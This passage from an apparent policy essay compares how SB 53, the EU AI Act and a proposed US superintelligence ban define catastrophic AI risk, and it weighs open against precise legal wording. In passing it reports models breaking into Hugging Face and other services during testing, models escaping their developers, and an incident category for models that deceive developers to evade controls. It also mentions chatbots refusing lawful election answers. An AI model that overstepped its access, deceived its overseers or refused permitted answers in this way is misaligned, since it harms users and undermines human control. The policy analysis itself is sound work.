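Of the three invented complaints used earlier to test the AI Act, only the one about a bioweapon fits SB 53. A campaign that uses a model to win over millions of voters kills nobody and destroys no property, and persuasion is not a listed cause. CV-sorting software that marks down foreign-sounding names falls outside the law for the same reasons. An official probably could not bring either case in by interpretation, which gives people who fear overreach the certainty they want. California's laws on deepfakes and automated decision-making, reported in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, may still cover these harms.

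The words "single incident" in SB 53 exclude harm that is catastrophic only in total. Suppose thousands of criminals use the same model to run automated scams, and together they take $10,000 from each of 200,000 people. The $2 billion in losses would come from thousands of separate crimes, so the risk probably would not qualify as catastrophic. But SB 53 does not define "single incident", so the Attorney General could argue that the thefts were one incident if one autonomous system had carried them all out as a single campaign.

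Accidents are a less obvious gap. While the EU's Code was being drafted, Hugging Face warned of a global outage caused by faulty AI-written code. Such an outage could cost far more than $1 billion, but it would fall outside laws that cover only weapons, attacks and escapes from control. SB 1047 would have covered more accidents, because its list of crimes included those that require only recklessness or gross negligence.

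Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who closely supervises a model while it shuts down a hospital network may therefore fall outside the definition, even though the damage is the same. The law does not define "meaningful", "expert-level" or "materially contribute". A court would have to interpret these terms, and the law requires it to do so "liberally" to serve the law's purposes. The numerical thresholds exclude small harms, but whether a large harm is covered could depend on words as open to argument as those in the AI Act.

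### Near misses

A company has to assess catastrophic risks before anything goes wrong, so a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen is covered even if nobody has tried. The gap for near misses is in incident reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours. Both laws recognise four kinds:

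- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers events that cause no injury or loss. If a model helped someone make a pathogen and the police arrested that person before they released the pathogen, the developer would not have to tell the state. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt as a result. Signatories of the EU's Code have five days to report such a theft.

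The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026 also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Unless the break-in injured someone or caused enormous damage, OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if the models had deceived the company. Even then, OpenAI could have argued about whether the test was designed to provoke the deception.

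The gap was deliberate. While SB 53 was before the legislature, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. After the break-ins, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Asking publicly for wider wording, as Newsom did, takes longer than reinterpreting the old text but leaves less doubt about what the law covers.

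### SB 53 in practice and federal law

Little public evidence shows how companies and officials apply California's definition. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as are companies' assessments of risks from internal use of their models. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will give the legislature and governor anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Companies publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments, but may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set up standards and a registry for independent AI auditors, who may eventually provide an outside check.

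*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. On that view, the reporting rules matter more than the penalties, and a definition that leaves out most near misses excludes some of the most useful evidence. Singer and colleagues think California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

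Federal law does not seem to have displaced the state definitions by late 2026. President Trump's December 2025 order discouraged states from regulating AI, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Two months after the order, Wiener told a conference that it was "absurd" for Washington to pass no rules and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Congress could override state statutes, and a House bill would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, but Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to committees in December 2025.

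SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's. California's yearly recommendations on covered models must also follow any federal definition consistent with SB 53's purposes.

### A ban on "precursors" to superintelligence

A federal bill shows that a list can look precise and still be broad. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve. The bill has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say,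 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The sponsors have described the bill's main term, superintelligence, in two ways. Their one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" people at mental work in many different areas, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Today's best models arguably already match people on a broad range of tasks, so the summary's definition might ban products now on sale. It would be harder to argue that these models exceed people in most domains.

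The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's definition of this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The article argues that leading models already have both of these. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

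The wording mostly supports this claim. The bill covers systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research as well as those that "automate" it, so it could apply to today's models even if they can't do all of the research without people. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a developer facing 20 years in prison would not want to rely on it falling short. After the summer's break-ins, it is even harder to argue that today's models lack the hacking trait.

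The sponsors would probably not dispute that the bill covers current systems. They wrote in their press release that models can already "automate research to build smarter AI", and Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to replace humans in developing new AI. The breadth therefore looks intentional, at least for the leading companies. It is less clear whether the sponsors meant to cover everyone the wording could reach. Read literally, "possess" could include a researcher who had downloaded a model that speeds up AI development.

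SB 53 could define a catastrophe by its casualties because it was mainly meant to make companies disclose how they manage risk. Sanders and Casar want to prevent a system that humans cannot control, and they argue that a ban would be useless by the time anyone could count the system's victims. On this reasoning, early signs have to be enough to trigger a law, even if some systems that show them would have turned out to be harmless. The sponsors cite the escapes of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as evidence that companies are already losing control. Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Sanders told reporters he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be caught asleep at the wheel, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

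The day before the sponsors' press release, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. If officials adopted this usage, federal documents would use the same term for a spam filter and for a system that the bill's sponsors want to destroy, and only the statutory definition would distinguish the two.

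In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republican support. The existing bill uses that phrase only once and does not define it, according to Reason. Anyone drafting a narrower ban would have to decide how much help from AI to allow, since AI already does part of the research at the leading companies. They could set a numerical limit on how far AI may speed up research, but companies and regulators would then need an agreed way to measure the speedup.

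## Open wording, precise wording and the cost of each

A numerical limit on how far AI may speed up research would be fairly clear to developers, once everyone agreed how to measure the speedup. Lawyers call this kind of provision a rule, because it settles in advance what people may do, as a speed limit does. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and drivers learn exactly what it requires only when a police officer or court applies it. In the AI Act, the threshold of 10^25 training operations is a rule, while the definition of systemic risk works mostly as a standard.

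### What precision means

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) splits precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if everyone it addresses agrees on what its words mean, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted.

Diver's example is an official who wants airline pilots to retire once the risk of accidents outweighs the cost of training replacements. The official could choose between three wordings:

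- nobody may fly a commercial airplane after their sixtieth birthday;
- nobody may fly one if they pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident";
- nobody may fly one if they match any of the disqualifying combinations in a set of tables covering age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on.

The birthday rule is easy to understand and apply, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. "Unreasonable risk" seems to match the official's aim, but people will interpret it very differently. The tables are objective and may sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use. Fixing the faults of one version tends to introduce those of another. For instance, if the official lets "reasonably healthy" pilots fly past sixty, someone has to decide who is reasonably healthy.

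Diver also doubts that adding a list of factors to a vague term helps much if nobody defines the factors or says how much weight each one carries. This criticism fits Recital 110 and Annex XIII of the AI Act rather well, because both give officials and companies many factors to consider without telling them how to reach an answer.

Precise wording can fail because its author drew the line in the wrong place. The compute threshold, for example, covers ageing models and misses some biological ones. Open wording avoids that mistake, but the officials and companies who apply it can misread it, and they may be harder to hold responsible than a legislature.

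Legislators also have reasons to prefer open wording. Diver expects groups with divergent values to choose it because it leaves them less to agree on, especially if fewer people will fill in the details. The AI Act fits this pattern, since lawmakers settled on "systemic risk" in a late political deal, and thirteen experts and the Commission then had to argue about what it included.

Diver expects sensible policymakers to accept flexible or intricate wording where wrongly including or excluding a case would do serious harm. Here, wrongly excluding a case could let through a pathogen, and wrongly including one could suppress lawful speech, so his theory does not favour either side. It does suggest that a law on catastrophic AI risk should be closer to the pilot tables than to the birthday rule. The Code, with its lists of capabilities and tendencies, is closer to the tables than the Act is.

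The Commission could try measuring these qualities in a way Diver suggests. It could describe the three complaints about a pathogen, election persuasion and biased CV screening to fifty compliance lawyers and ask which involve a systemic risk. The share who agreed with each other would measure transparency, and the time they took to answer would measure accessibility. Congruence would be harder to measure because the lawmakers themselves disagree about the right answers.

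### When officials settle the content

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between the two mainly as one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while officials or courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule costs more to make because lawmakers have to work out the answers in advance, while a standard costs more to use because every company has to predict the answer and every official has to work it out again. A rule is therefore worth its higher initial cost when the same question comes up often.

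Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law is. A speed limit that varied with the weather, the road and the vehicle would still be a rule, and a judge applying the standard of "reasonable care" might consider only speed. The common complaint that rules are crude may be about particular rules that are too simple.

Companies assess safety before each release, so the law's wording is applied often even though catastrophes are rare. If it were applied only after a catastrophe, a standard would seem better, because lawmakers would waste effort on detailed rules for disasters that never happen. But a court that decides after a pandemic which precautions a company should have taken has decided too late. The Code's chairs had 5 to 15 providers in mind, few enough for officials to discuss hard cases with each company. If hundreds of models cross the threshold,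 working out the answers once and publishing them would take much less work.

The Code already requires companies to set measurable tiers in advance for its four specified risks, and leaves other risks more open. This division makes sense if those four are the risks that most often need an answer, but less sense for a company that receives questions about elections every day and still has to guess what the Act requires.

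### Obeying the letter of the law

Diver and Kaplow are mostly concerned with honest mistakes. The sociologist Doreen McBarnet and the lawyer Christopher Whelan studied what they called "creative compliance", in which people who understand the law well use its wording to escape it. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes how British financial firms avoided national insurance, a tax on wages, by paying bonuses in shares. The government extended the tax to payments in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms then paid in fine wine, which employees could sell at once but which was not traded on a recognised exchange.

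McBarnet and Whelan's best-known example is the "orphan subsidiary". British law in 1985 required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. A company counted as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its equity or controlled who sat on its board. A parent could avoid both tests by giving its bank half the company's shares and the right to appoint half the directors, while giving its own directors two votes each. The parent then controlled every decision and could keep the company's debts off its books.

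Lawmakers responded in 1989 with a broader definition based on who actually exercised control, and they deliberately did not define control further. Companies then set up joint ventures owned equally by two partners, each of which said that neither was in control. The open wording made avoidance harder but did not end it.

AI developers could use similar methods. A company could stop a training run just short of 10^25 operations, or move a model into an affiliate with little revenue to escape a law that covers only large developers. California's law counts the revenue of affiliates together, which blocks the simplest form of the second method. But it defines an affiliate by "control", the concept that caused trouble in British accounting.

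McBarnet also found that broad principles tend to narrow in practice. Britain's accounting standards body wanted companies to report the substance of their transactions, whatever their legal form. The standard took nine years and four drafts. Companies demanded a lot of guidance, and some then treated its examples as new rules to work around. By 2001 the enforcement panel had used the principle only once, against a small company. It had never used its power to override accounts that followed the rules but gave a misleading picture. McBarnet and Whelan think the panel was cautious partly because losing a case could weaken the power, and even a win could give companies new wording to exploit.

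This is evidence against assuming that officials with broad powers will keep expanding them. McBarnet points out, though, that an unused power can still influence companies, because they do not know when the regulator will act. That uncertainty is helpful against creative accounting, but it could lead a chatbot company to block lawful answers as well as dangerous ones.

### A break-even calculation

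Suppose lawmakers must choose between a closed list of catastrophic risks and an open list that also covers dangers they have not named. The open list helps if it prevents a catastrophe that the closed list would have missed, and does harm if officials use it for something lawmakers never intended. In a simple comparison of average yearly costs, open wording pays when:

*p* × *L* × *s* > *q* × *C*

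Here *p* is the yearly chance of an unlisted catastrophe, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *s* is the share of that loss that open wording would prevent. The yearly chance of overreach is *q*, and its cost is *C*.

In this invented example, an unlisted catastrophe would cost €50 billion, and open wording would prevent half of that loss, a benefit of €25 billion. Open wording also carries a 30% chance each year of overreach costing €1 billion, or €300 million a year on average. It therefore breaks even if the chance of an unlisted catastrophe is 1.2% a year (€300 million divided by €25 billion), or about one every 83 years. If the chance is higher, open wording is worth its cost.

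| Change to the invented numbers | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| The loss is €500 billion | 0.12% |
| Open wording prevents only 10% of the loss | 6% |
| Overreach costs €5 billion | 6% |
| The chance of overreach is 5% | 0.2% |
| The loss is €500 billion and the chance of overreach is 5% | 0.02% |
| Open wording prevents 10% of the loss and overreach costs €5 billion | 30% |

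The last two results differ by a factor of 1,500, although none of the assumptions is absurd. The calculation is too sensitive to those assumptions for lawmakers to base their choice of wording on it, but it shows what they would have to believe to prefer one.

The share of the loss that open wording prevents is probably the easiest number to exaggerate. Companies will not test for a danger nobody has thought of, even if the list is open. Open wording is most useful for dangers that researchers have noticed but lawmakers have not yet added to the list. If lawmakers would add half of these in time anyway, open wording prevents only an extra 25% of the loss, and the break-even chance doubles to 2.4%.

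The model also leaves out important harms. It assigns a number to overreach, but there is no obvious way to value the answers that voters never received because a chatbot refused to discuss candidates. People also disagree about whether this enforcement would be harmful, since the negotiators who wanted the Code to cover election manipulation would count at least some of it as a benefit.

Lost trust could matter more. If officials used a law against pandemics to supervise political answers, voters might turn against the whole law, including its rules on pathogens. Even without a backlash, the extra work could distract a small office. Suppose the listed catastrophes have a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost €500 billion, and the distraction lowers the share that the office prevents by five percentage points. Open wording would then cost another €250 million a year, and the break-even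 chance would rise from 1.2% to 2.2%.

The model also omits a drawback of precise wording, which is that companies can exploit an exact threshold to avoid their duties on the listed risks. It doesn't work for losses that nobody can sensibly put a value on, such as human extinction. If a loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it justifies open wording, but the same argument would justify giving officials almost any power.

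Experience would be a poor guide to which wording is better. Suppose the true chance of an unlisted catastrophe is 1.2% a year, which makes the two wordings equally good. Over 20 years, there would be about six cases of overreach on average, and a 79% chance of no unlisted catastrophe. If none occurred, open wording would look like a mistake, even though it was no worse than precise wording.

### Ways to limit an open term

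Lawmakers can combine open and precise wording, and several drafting devices reduce the risk of overreach without freezing a law completely.

The most obvious compromise between open and precise wording is a closed list with an amendment procedure. Its main weakness is delay, and whoever can amend the list also gains much of the power that the closed wording was supposed to limit. Article 7 of the AI Act restricts that power by letting the Commission add high-risk uses only in areas already on the list, and only if the new use is at least as risky as the existing ones. American drug law reduces the delay by letting the Attorney General put a new drug on the strictest list for two years to avoid an imminent danger to the public. The listing can be extended by one year while the permanent procedure continues. A similar power would let an AI regulator respond quickly to a new danger. Officials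 could still misuse it, but the addition would be public and would expire.

Numerical floors, such as the casualty and damage thresholds in California and New York, exclude small harms, but they are easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Before a release, the number of deaths is a forecast, usually the company's own. A company that forecasts 40 deaths instead of 60 may avoid the duty. A floor also does little to limit the type of harm, because an election result or a badly designed tax could cost more than $1 billion, so lawmakers also need to list the causes that count.

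Lawmakers could add an exclusion clause stating that nothing in the law allows officials to order changes to lawful political speech. This would ease much of the fear of overreach, but McBarnet lists exemptions among the first things that companies look for when they want to avoid a law. A foreign influence campaign may consist largely of lawful statements, so a provider could claim that the exclusion covers it and stop testing for manipulation. A narrower clause could forbid orders about the content of lawful speech but keep the duty to test. It would work better because it separates the power to require assessments from the power to control content, as Husovec does for the Commission.

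Sunset dates make a law or a power expire unless legislators renew it. This forces them to check whether officials have used an open term as intended, though the date offers little protection if they expect renewal to be routine. The law can also expire by accident or because a few people object. In July 2023, the US Congress let the legal authority lapse for a programme meant to keep terrorists from obtaining dangerous chemicals from industrial sites, although the danger remained. An expiry date therefore suits an emergency addition, or a disputed item on a list, better than the core duties on pathogens.

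Lawmakers could also require a supermajority to add a risk to the list, so that a narrow majority could not add its political opponents' speech. But a minority could then block a necessary addition, as a single permanent member can at the UN Security Council. Officials could also avoid the vote by interpreting an existing item, such as harmful manipulation, more broadly. The requirement therefore works only if the listed items are fairly precise. It also needs a rule for removing items, because a simple majority might otherwise remove a risk that it could not add back on its own.

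As a last device, Hacker and colleagues propose separating the test for covered models from the list of risks. Lawmakers could select models by training compute, benchmark results, release date or provider size. The current definition ties the test to the risks. It becomes especially unclear if progress slows, because it is then hard to say which models count as the most advanced.

Hacker and colleagues want systemic risk to cover more harms, but lawmakers who fear overreach could use the same structure with a short, closed list of harms. They could then update the compute threshold without reopening the argument about elections. The structure's weakness is that its tests can miss dangerous models. A release-date test exempts older models that may still be dangerous, and a company-size test misses dangerous models from small laboratories.

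### The ban on AI-made sexual images

In 2026, EU lawmakers named a new harm instead of stretching an old term when they banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission's original proposal to amend the AI Act did not include the ban. The Council and the Parliament each added a version in March, after the scandal over images made with Grok.

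| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments to the AI Act, without the ban |
| 26 January 2026 | The Commission opens its investigation of X over Grok under the DSA |
| March 2026 | The Council and the Parliament add a ban to their negotiating positions |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators agree on the text |
| 16 June 2026 | The Parliament approves it |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts it |
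| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

Negotiators agreed on the ban 101 days after the Grok investigation began. It became law after six months and began to apply after ten. This is fast for the EU, which took more than three years to pass the AI Act.

The timing was lucky, however. The Commission had already proposed the amending law for other reasons, as its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) explains, and lawmakers wanted to finish before the high-risk rules took effect on 2 August. The harm was also visible, with identifiable victims and few people willing to defend it. A danger that appears only in laboratory tests would attract less attention, and lawmakers might have to start a new bill. The Act requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices every year, but the first review identified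 the images as a possible gap only after negotiators had agreed on the ban.

The Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Under a two-thirds requirement, the amendments would have passed if abstentions were excluded (88% in favour) but failed if abstentions were counted (65%). Many abstainers may have objected to the delayed high-risk rules in the same package, so a two-thirds requirement could have blocked a ban that most of them supported.

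Officials could not easily have reached the same result by interpreting "systemic risk" more broadly. Hacker and colleagues note that image models far from the frontier can produce fake nudes, so it is hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. Even if officials had succeeded, the duty would have applied only to the few providers in the top tier. The ban covers AI systems of any size, including small apps built for this purpose, and breaking it can lead to the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

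Writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) pointed out in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* that the DSA also left a gap, because it mainly deals with how such images spread. They supported adding the ban to the AI Act, which can cover the tool that makes the images. The two new prohibitions are the first additions to the Act's list of banned practices, according to the guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

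The ban defines the harm precisely. In the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, it covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It excludes editing tools that neither expose more of the person's intimate parts nor change the sexual activity shown. An app that corrects the colours in an existing nude photograph would therefore not be banned for doing so.

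The duties of companies are less precise. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant modification of the system, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This wording leaves room for argument about how much testing and filtering is enough. It would be harder to replace with numbers, because the methods for removing clothes from a photograph, and for preventing it, will keep changing.

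This combination of a named harm and an open duty also seems a good model for catastrophic risks. An official could not use the phrase "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to bring answers about elections under the ban, because it applies only to sexual material. The ban on non-consensual images still does not cover a realistic image of a person who does not exist, and it may not cover an image that puts a real person in a bikini, depending on how courts interpret "intimate parts". To cover such cases, lawmakers would have to amend the text again.
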